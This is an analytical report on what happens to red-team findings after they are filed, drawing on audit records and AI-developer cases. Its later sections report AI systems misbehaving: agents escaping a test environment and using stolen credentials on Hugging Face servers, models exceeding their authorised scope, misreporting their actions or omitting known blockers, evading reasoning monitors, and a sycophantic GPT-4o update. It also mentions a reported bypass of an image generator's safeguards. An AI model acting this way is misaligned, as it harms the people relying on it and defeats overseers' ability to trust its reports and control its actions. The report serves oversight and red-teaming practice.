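The main objection to this advice on tact is that it trains people to write the third version. The objection is strong because a tester who softens a report gets a friendlier response immediately, while any harm comes later and affects somebody else. None of the interview studies measured whether diplomatic advocates understate risks, and the advocates might not have noticed themselves doing it.

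Red teams can settle the facts before anyone works on the tone of a finding. The tester records the evidence, and a second tester rates the severity using that evidence and the company's written scale. After that, anyone may change the wording, but the rating changes only if somebody supplies a new fact and signs the change.

A team can also test whether its tact obscures how serious a finding is. It could give the blunt draft to one colleague and the polite draft to another, neither of whom knows the case, and ask each to rate the severity. Two people may differ by chance, but if readers of polite drafts regularly give lower ratings, the polite wording is obscuring how serious the findings are. Nobody in these studies tried this, though it would take little effort.

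A red team can limit who hears about a finding without understating it. One security advocate in Haney's talk said that people would "freak out" if they knew everything the advocate knew, and preferred to tell a few people who could fix things quietly. This is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, if those few people see the full evidence and include someone with the authority to delay the launch.

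### The cost of being turned down

Even a well-written finding may change nothing. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues said that people are worn down by the unpaid preparation, the advocacy itself, and requests for resources that get "shut down over and over again", and that this damages one's self-esteem. Many advocates did the work on top of their normal jobs because they cared about it, so a refusal felt personal. It was especially discouraging when leaders praised responsible AI but didn't set goals for it or reward the people who did it.

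*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also found emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who kept raising concerns about fairness. Women and members of racial minorities reported extra strain when colleagues implicitly expected them to speak for everyone who wasn't present.

Red teamers have some protection from this because their employer pays them to find fault, and a working attack shows they were right about something even when nobody acts on it. But advocates with formal roles were frustrated too, and some red teamers face the pressure from managers that Ren and colleagues describe.

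Fatigue can also bias what a red team tests. One advocate found working with people who didn't care so draining that they now mostly worked with people who did. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees likewise ended up working on products whose teams had a personal interest in ethics and time to help. It is understandable for volunteers to avoid burnout this way, but a red team that did the same would test careful product groups more than hostile ones, even as its record of repairs improved.

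Duran and colleagues recommend that companies formally recognise and reward advocacy and help advocates support one another. Red teams could also insist on a written reply to every serious finding. Even a reply that rejects the finding, for example because an existing safeguard blocks the attack, will help the tester write a better report next time. If a manager assigns tests according to risk, testers don't have to choose between working with a friendly product group and testing a dangerous product.

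## Records of what happens to findings after they are reported

Tickets, test reports and audits can show whether anyone fixed the flaw behind a disputed finding, whereas interviews record what people thought of the finding. Most of the public records come from US government agencies and companies that sell security testing, and AI developers publish much less. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that detailed reports on flaws and their mitigation aren't always available, and that there is no standard for evaluating how well a mitigation worked.

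### Confirming and rating a finding

Triage means sorting findings by urgency so that engineers know what to repair first. Someone first checks that the finding is real and new, and that it concerns a system the company can change. These checks can be slow. In HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026), security leaders put the average time to validate a critical finding at 30 hours. HackerOne runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws and sells help with handling the reports.

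Some reports fail because the company doesn't regard the problem as a vulnerability. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. Only 64% had a channel for such reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Vendors ruled issues connected with AI features out of scope more often than any other kind. An internal red team doesn't need the public channel, but it may meet the same attitude among engineers who see a stolen password as a security flaw but a chatbot's bad answer as a quirk.

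The triager then rates the finding's severity, a step some companies automate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that assigns one of five levels. The level depends on the category of harm and on a score between 0 and 1 for how completely the model complied with the attacker. Each record also includes the prompt, the response and a link to the whole conversation.

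Rating findings this way is fast and consistent, but two attacks that get full compliance in the same category receive the same rating even if one works every time and the other once in a thousand tries. The number of people who use the product doesn't affect the rating either. The record also has no place for an owner, a deadline or a decision, so a company that relies on such a tool has to track those elsewhere.

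### Waiting for time and an owner

A rated finding joins a list of work that also includes new features. Suppose a product team completes five items a week, and a finding rated medium is sixth on its list. By the following week, five more urgent items have been added, including a request from a large customer and a critical flaw reported by the red team, so the finding is still sixth. Each week a manager decides that five other items matter more, and may be right every time. After a year the flaw is still unrepaired, as it would be if the manager had rejected the finding, but the red team has no rejection to appeal.

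Average repair times can hide findings like this one. HackerOne reports that its average resolution time fell from 135 days to 62 while the backlog of open reports kept growing. Such an average normally covers only resolved reports, so a company can improve it by fixing easy flaws quickly and leaving the hard ones alone. The age of the oldest unresolved serious finding is more revealing.

Findings can also wait because nobody is responsible for fixing them. This happened at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. Its covert testers try to get dummy weapons and bombs through security, much as the aviation agency's red team did before 2001. The TSA's testers couldn't require other offices to help fix the problems they found, so in 2015 the agency set up a central process that was supposed to assign every vulnerability an owner.

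The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *TSA Covert Testing* (2019). The testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities, three of them directly about checkpoint and baggage screening. By September 2018, the new process had not closed any of them through its own mitigation steps. The TSA had closed one after two years, because an office had changed its policy in response to the testers' early results. Five others had owners, and work was under way on three of those. The remaining three had waited four, five and seven months for an owner, and all got one that month, while GAO was still collecting its figures. GAO testified the next year that, as of June 2019, mitigation steps had still not closed any vulnerabilities.

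The TSA had taken interim measures against some of these weaknesses, and a few needed new technology. But changes of leadership or staff had helped delay two of the repairs by more than two years. The office responsible for enforcing deadlines hadn't set any, and nobody was assigned to escalate stalled cases, so work on a vulnerability could lapse when one person changed jobs.

Secrecy can have the same effect. In 2026 The Daily Beast, citing CBS, reported that a later red team from the department's inspector general had also got simulated weapons past screeners. According to that account, officials classified the results as top secret, which kept them from the TSA's leaders, the people who could fix the weakness. The inspector general reportedly asked permission to tell them and received no answer.

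### Disputes over realism

Builders often accept that an attack worked but deny that a real attacker could carry it out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes this dispute at the Pentagon, where testers found serious vulnerabilities in nearly every major weapon system they tested between 2012 and 2017. Officials from one weapons programme objected that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations replied that an enemy could spend months or years on the attack, while most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Giving testers inside information helped make up for the lack of time, as one team had only 41 hours.

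The testers' reply is good, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Testing with inside access shows that a flaw exists, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to find. An AI red team that has read an assistant's confidential instructions has the same problem. It could ask a colleague who hasn't read them to attempt the attack for a week. Success would settle the dispute, while failure would give the builders some evidence for their view, though a patient attacker may spend a year trying.

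If a ticket dismisses a finding only as "unrealistic", nobody can check that judgement later. Engineers who think an attack is unrealistic should write down the condition they believe no attacker will meet, such as knowing the assistant's instructions. If the instructions leak, someone can see that the reason no longer holds and reopen the finding.

### Repairs that people agreed to make

Agreed repairs are not always made. According to one test report that GAO reviewed, a weapons programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. The new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but that "for some reason it had not been implemented", and blamed contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

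GAO gives the 1 in 20 figure as an example from one report, though people sometimes quote it as the Pentagon's repair rate. The example shows that a finding can pass every stage of triage and still go unfixed if nobody checks that the approved repair reached the system. GAO also accepts that some delays are justified. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, and a faulty patch in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic.

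In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general followed up on what military organisations had done about vulnerabilities found by the department's cyber red teams. It recommended that Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Central and South America, rank each unmitigated vulnerability by risk and act immediately on the high-risk ones. For any vulnerabilities it couldn't mitigate at once, the command was to approve a plan with milestones. In mid-2026 a federal website still listed this recommendation as open, along with three others about the red teams' staffing, training and tools. The listing doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities remain. A recommendation can stay open because a command hasn't repaired anything or because it hasn't sent the auditors proof of its repairs.

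Broader audits also found security problems left unfixed, but they don't measure what happens to red-team findings. Another report by the DoD OIG counted 459 cybersecurity recommendations from auditors that were still open in August 2020, some dating back to 2011. Doyle (2025), in *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking*, reports that the Interior Department's inspector general found a "high number of unresolved critical and high impact vulnerabilities" despite past warnings. Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems, so none of this evidence shows how often findings are typically fixed.

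The Pentagon has tried a remedy that an AI developer could easily copy. In 2014 DOT&E, its operational testing office, added a "fix" phase after assessments because the same vulnerabilities kept turning up. A team explained to the defenders what each flaw meant, how to deal with it and whom to ask for help. By 2020 DOT&E had sponsored 65 events that set aside time for repairs. It doesn't report whether fewer vulnerabilities persisted as a result.

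Fixes can also take longer when the flaw is in the AI model's own behaviour. Engineers can change a filter in an afternoon, but correcting the model may require more training, and the company may prefer to wait for the next model. After retraining, the company has to repeat its other tests, since a model that has learned to ignore suspicious instructions may also ignore legitimate ones. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues similarly that, in ordinary software, most of the cost of a fix often comes from checking that the patch breaks nothing else, scheduling its release and getting customers to upgrade, rather than from writing it. The paper concedes that no published breakdown of costs confirms this.

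"Fix in the next model" is therefore often a reasonable decision, but it is easy to forget. When the next model arrives, an engineer may close every ticket about the old one without trying the attacks on the new one.

### Repair rates for AI findings

The most quoted repair rates for AI come from Cobalt, a security-testing company. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that customers had resolved 21% of serious findings from tests of products built on language models, compared with 69% across all types of test. In April 2026, Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reported that customers fixed 38% of high-risk language-model findings, still the lowest share for any type of application.

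The rise from 21% to 38% may mean that companies have become better at repairs, or that they have had longer to work on old findings. Cobalt profits when companies worry about unrepaired flaws, but it has thousands of test results that nobody else can see. Its customers seem to fix the easy flaws first. In the 2025 report, the serious language-model findings that they did fix took 19 days on average, the shortest time for any type of test.

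Cobalt attributes the low rate largely to flaws in models that its customers buy from other companies and can't alter. If so, the figures are a poor guide to what happens at an AI developer, which can alter its own model. The category also includes conventional software flaws. The most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI products was SQL injection, a decades-old way of attacking a website's database, which made up 19.4% of findings of all severities.

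"Risk acceptance" would be a generous term for all this, since Cobalt describes companies making "conscious or unconscious tradeoffs" between speed and security. Nobody decides on an unconscious tradeoff or gives reasons for it, so nobody can review it when the facts change.

Academic data on a narrower group of flaws look better. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) followed 53 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to tools such as databases. Maintainers gave 33 of them (62.3%) a high-priority mitigation and 8 a low-priority one. They replied to another 9 reports without mitigating the flaw and ignored the remaining 3. Repairs took 37.3 days on average. The flaws were in ordinary code that the maintainers controlled, which probably explains much of the difference from Cobalt's figures.

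*SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, concludes that whether a reported flaw gets fixed appears to depend on how the report reaches the owner of the code. Most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. But the makers of the Chrome browser, who have a practised system for handling outside reports, took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix reported flaws in 2026, down from 50 days in 2020 to 2023. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days.

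*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) likewise found no slowdown among distributors of the Linux operating system handling flaws from Project Glasswing, an effort to find vulnerabilities with a frontier AI model. Their median time to ship a fix stayed at one day. Distributors mostly pass on repairs written by others, which is the easiest part of the job. Still, a large number of findings doesn't have to overwhelm an organisation that has prepared for them.

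In their paper on red teaming 100 Microsoft products, Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what share of their findings were fixed. They describe five cases in detail and mention a fix in only one, which involved an outdated video component. The other four concern how models behave: an image that tricked a model into giving illegal advice, an automated telephone scam, replies to distressed users, and gender bias in pictures. Microsoft may have fixed those too, and the paper may leave this out because it is about finding risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ask other red teams to build tools that make findings easier to track.

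None of these figures measures the share of an AI developer's own red-team findings that it fixed. A developer could calculate this share from its tickets in a day and publish it without revealing any attacks.

### Two readings of 3 in 200

People can agree on a test result and still disagree about what to do about it. Suppose engineers add a filter to the email assistant, and the red team's malicious link now gets through in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%.

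The engineer in charge imagines 100 scammers a day who each try once, on different users. The filter misses 1.5% of attempts, so the company should expect 1.5 failures a day, and most users will never see a bad link. Deferring the finding looks sensible when the same engineer also has to fix a bug that loses 40 people's drafts every day.

The red teamer imagines one scammer who wants to get into a particular company and sends 100 emails to its staff. Each email has a 98.5% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.985^100, or about 22%. The scammer therefore has about a 78% chance of getting at least one link through, so deferring the finding now looks reckless.

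Both calculations are correct. The engineer counted failures across all users, while the red teamer calculated a persistent attacker's chance of success. The count is more useful if each failure does a little harm, such as showing an advertisement. The attacker's chance matters more if a single failure is enough to steal the payroll. A severity scale should specify which number to use for each kind of harm, because otherwise each side will pick the one that suits it.

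The 78% figure also holds only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the company blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, the scammer's chance falls to about 14%, so a limit on repeated attempts may be a better mitigation than another filter. But if the red team sent 200 differently worded emails and three of those wordings work every time, a scammer who learns one of the three will succeed at the first attempt. The record needs to show whether the team sent one email 200 times or 200 different emails once each.

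Three successes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%, so the scammer with 100 attempts has between about a 27% and a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If an engineer and a red teamer disagree about whether the danger is tolerable, they may do better to run another thousand attempts before they continue arguing.

### How much a clean retest proves

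Suppose the engineers then improve the filter, and the red team repeats the test and gets no successes in 200 attempts. This result is weaker evidence for closing the finding than it looks.

If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 200 clean attempts would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 1.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives roughly the same answer.) The retest therefore only just rules out the team's original failure rate, because the assistant would still have had about a 5% chance of passing if the new filter had changed nothing.

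The team needs about 2,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below 0.15%, a tenth of the original. If one of the 2,000 succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 0.24%, and the team has to run more attempts or accept the higher bound. At a rate of 0.15%, a scammer who sends 100 emails still has about a 14% chance of getting at least one through.

A program can quickly check whether the link appeared in 2,000 attempts, but when a person has to judge each answer, the checking takes 33 hours at one minute per answer. The red team and the builders should agree on the number of attempts before the retest, based on how much harm a failure would do. If they wait until they have seen the first 200 results, the builders will want to stop and the red team will want to continue.

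These bounds apply only to the kind of attempt the team repeated, so some of the 2,000 attempts should use wordings the engineers haven't seen.

### When deferral is sound

Many findings aren't worth fixing, and some are wrong. HackerOne reported in April 2026 that about 25% of the findings on its platform were exploitable. An internal red team should do much better than the outsiders who submit most of those reports, but it will still sometimes mistake an odd answer for a dangerous one.

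Repairs can also do damage. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four AI models repaired security flaws in code that AI had written, and between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new finding. Human engineers may do better or worse, but each change carries some risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that mitigations for AI systems can create new risks. They describe the aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. A flaw that takes an expert a month to exploit for a gain of $50 can wait, especially if engineers could use the time to fix one that an unskilled attacker could exploit immediately.

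What separates a sound deferral from neglect is whether a named person with the authority to decide made the decision, gave a reason that others can check, set a date for reviewing it, and arranged a retest. For the email assistant, an invented record might read:

> The product director for email has deferred the repair of the link finding because the first release summarises internal mail only, so an outside scammer can't reach the assistant. The decision belongs to the post, so a successor inherits it. It is due for review on 30 June, or before any release that reads outside mail, if that comes sooner. In the two weeks before the review, the red team will run 2,000 attempts on the current build, including 20 new wordings. If nobody reviews the decision, the finding goes to the chief product officer on 1 July and blocks the next release.

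The record names the post as well as the person to guard against staff changes, which stalled repairs at the TSA. The reason it gives is a fact about the product that anyone can look up, unlike "low risk" or "unrealistic". That fact also makes clear what would put the decision out of date, so the review has a trigger as well as a date. If the company starts summarising outside mail in May, a review at the end of June would be too late.

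The retest comes before the review because the assistant will have changed by then. A new model may have removed the flaw, in which case the company can close the finding, or made it much worse. Without a retest, the director would be deciding in June based on evidence from March.

The last line matters most when people are busy. Deadlines slip for good reasons, and GAO suggested that the TSA could set longer ones for difficult repairs and adjust them when problems arose. But somebody should have to ask for the extension. If deadlines are extended automatically when nobody responds, findings can again stay open indefinitely. A manager can watch for this by counting how often each finding has been extended and checking whether the reason ever changes. If a fourth extension is still "because of the launch" after three launches, the finding is being neglected.

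Keeping a full record for every trivial flaw would be too much work, so a company could require one only for serious findings and let product teams reject minor ones in batches, with a sentence of explanation.

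## Cases at AI developers: warnings overruled, heeded and disputed

Some disputes are about a whole release rather than a single flaw. A few such disputes at AI developers have become public, usually because a launch went wrong, a journalist found out or somebody lost their job. Most of the details come from the companies or from employees who disagreed with them, and both have reputations to protect. The people who gave the warnings weren't always red teamers.

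### A ChatGPT update that "felt" slightly off

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to launch comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

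OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. The company had also run A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of other users, and the people given the update seemed to like it. Staff with long experience of designing the model's behaviour had also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off.

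People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of the update. Some of the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy either, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

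The testers' warning was a weak signal, and the decision looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious problem, and testers are uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 good ones. Then only 8 of the 35 updates that worry them, or about 23%, have a serious problem. Cancelling all 35 would be excessive, but a 23% chance easily justifies taking a few days to find out what is bothering the testers, particularly when users already have a working version. OpenAI describes its choice as withholding the update or launching it, and doesn't mention this third option.

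The testers could have written 50 messages in which a user describes a foolish plan, and sent them to both versions of the model. Someone who didn't know which version had written which reply could then have counted how often each version encouraged the user. An engineer could rerun that test to check a result such as "31 of 50, up from 12". But the testers would first have had to suspect that the problem was excessive agreement, which is much easier to see afterwards.

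The user tests were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI trains a model towards answers that score well on several measures, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this addition and other changes together weakened the measure that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests also use these ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on them whether or not its advice is good. The testers were judging something else, so their doubts deserved more weight than another favourable test result would have.

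OpenAI promised a long list of changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block one.
- It would block launches on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
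- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it.
- It would improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

Before this, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to stop a release. The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is probably the most important one, because the next problem may again be one that nobody has written a test for. It is also the hardest to verify from outside, because a company can more easily show that it has added a test for sycophancy than that it now listens to a tester who can't quite say what is wrong.

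### An engineer's warnings about Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, reported a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones wasn't on a red team and had been testing the product in his own time. By his account, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024 and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March.

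Jones's complaint had broadened by March, when CNBC reported that ordinary requests could produce violent or sexualised pictures. Its journalists recreated examples. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the generator until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

Microsoft and OpenAI had replied in January that they had investigated the technique Jones reported and that it did not get past their safety systems. In March Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged people to use its internal reporting channels. Within days of its first story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts in question, though others still produced violent pictures.

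Whether the original technique worked is still disputed. The pictures are much better documented, and the companies' denial in January didn't address them, because ordinary requests don't bypass anything. This is a reason for red teams to file such claims separately. When one complaint combines a disputed claim with a solid one, the builders can rebut the first and feel that they have answered both.

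Microsoft investigated one part of Jones's warning and eventually acted on some of the rest. Jones alleges that the company knew about the harmful pictures for months before acting. The new blocks came after the press coverage, which suggests that publicity helped, but Microsoft may already have been working on them.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task.

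In response, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model.

On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had performed worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet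 the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond what it was asked to do without asking for further directions.

An agent that oversteps its permissions is more dangerous if it also misreports what it did. If it deletes files it shouldn't have touched and admits it, somebody can restore them and restrict its access, but an agent that reports that everything went to plan may keep its access for months. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help. Users would therefore have had fewer chances to notice such behaviour.

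In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, supports the decision but points out that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean a slight decline or a very large one.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and no regulator required it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company shouldn't make it. Jain explained the decision to the press but may not have made it alone. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, another of the scientists who welcomed the news, wants a way for outsiders to find out how companies reach such decisions. It would help anyone interested in red teams to know who first noticed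 the problem, whether anyone argued for launching the model anyway, and how the company settled any disagreement.

The decision had a commercial cost. It came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and Jackson notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also expects some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, and replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That is a fair answer, but launching could have hurt OpenAI more than cancelling did. The Hugging Face break-in was only about two months old, and another incident involving a model that the company knew to be worse would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI had also released three other models that month, so its customers weren't short of new products. The case is good evidence that test results can stop a major launch, but weaker evidence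 that a company will put safety ahead of its own interests, because cancelling may also have served OpenAI's interests.

GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that this model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. According to Jackson, the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had itself described as real. The same model scored 0% on OpenAI's own test of overstepping. Comparing a new model with the last one gives a company a simple rule for releases, but the rule's usefulness depends on how well the last model behaved and how accurately the tests measured that.

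### What OpenAI said when the next model came out

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and work on its faults in later versions. Barez cautioned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause, and that the company would need evidence from other tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests and their results, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that holds up a task. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment evaluations, particularly those that involve working as an agent, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But both were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on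 their work. For example, a model that couldn't run the final check on a program might deliver the program without mentioning the check.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of reporting. The two decisions may be consistent. The decline may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, and leaving an obstacle out of a report may be less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did. Or the company may have become more willing to accept the problem after seven weeks without the new model. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the threshold OpenAI applied to each, to tell these explanations apart.

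Mowshowitz isn't reassured by the similar scores, because evaluations probably become more misleading as models improve. The card gives this worry some support. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Still, OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, and a user who knows that the model may omit obstacles can at least ask about them.

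OpenAI therefore heeded the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra completely in September, but by November it had openly accepted a version of one of the same problems without cancelling a launch.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the company's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

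OpenAI first said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures, which broke the trust that its work depends on. On October 9 it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it didn't disclose what they were. It also didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

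The three researchers dispute this account in a four-page letter published on October 8. They deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on September 1 about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They also describe Balesni's work with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

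Korbak says he was told, in conversation and not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told the reason was accessing an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed a request to remove it once it was no longer needed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

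These accounts don't establish that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers, or that the researchers broke its rules. The timing is consistent with both explanations. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in, and the dismissals followed about a month later, which could suggest retaliation. But employees who investigate an incident and brief outside auditors also handle a lot of sensitive information, so they have more opportunities to break a rule about it.

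The researchers have given more detail than OpenAI, which makes their account easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. A former employee can choose which details to publish, while an employer may have legal reasons to say little about individuals. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To settle the matter, an independent reviewer would have to read the policies and the messages, find out when and why the investigation began, and check how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things.

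The researchers say they are writing mainly to defend the company's open culture. They fear that their abrupt dismissals, and what people have said about them since, have made their former colleagues afraid to speak up. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who doesn't know what the three did can't tell what to avoid, and the safest course is to say as little as possible to outside assessors. A red teamer might then hesitate to give an assessor the log of an attack, though explaining the attack may be part of the job. OpenAI could reduce that risk without discussing anyone's case by telling staff exactly what they may share with assessors and who can approve sharing anything else.

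The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI named as embedded assessors in November, so the dismissals did not end that relationship. METR's selection does not show why the company dismissed the three, and the researchers' public protest may have influenced what it did next.

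### Staff fears about unreleased models

The most recent and least specific warning came from employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many of them no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

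OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

Axios reported a widespread opinion among employees, and outsiders can't rate its severity as they could a finding's. The employees have seen tests that the public hasn't, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But people who work together influence one another, so some of the worried employees may be repeating their colleagues' conclusions. It would be more informative to know which tests the models failed, how often, and whether the people who ran those tests are the worried ones.

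Anthropic makes a good point in its reply, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during testing, and no customer was using them. Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray reports her saying that OpenAI wants its model development to be safe inside the company as well as at release. A red team that can block a launch but has no say over internal use may still be unable to prevent this kind of incident.

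### Why one warning stopped a launch and another didn't

Three of these cases involved a decision about whether a particular model or product should be available to the public.

| | GPT-4o update | Microsoft's image generator | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Testers' unease about an unnamed problem | A disputed bypass, then pictures that journalists could recreate | Worse results than the previous model on two evaluations |
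| Timing | Before launch, alongside good user tests | After launch | Before launch, with a release planned for the next month |
| Release standard | None for sycophancy | Not clear from the public dispute | A safety "bar" that the model missed |
| Cost of waiting | Probably small | Withdrawing a product that people were using | A cancelled launch on the eve of a major conference |
| Result | OpenAI launched it and reversed the decision within days | The product stayed up, and Microsoft later blocked some prompts | OpenAI withheld it |

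OpenAI went ahead in 2025, when it had little to lose by waiting, and held back in 2026, when it had much more to lose, so the harm from a delay doesn't explain its decisions. Commercial pressure may still have mattered in both cases, but something else must have outweighed it in 2026.

One possible explanation is that a launch that looks minor gets less attention. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. An important new model gets more tests, and more senior people look at the results. If this explanation is right, a red team should worry about routine updates as well as major launches, because a routine update can reach just as many users.

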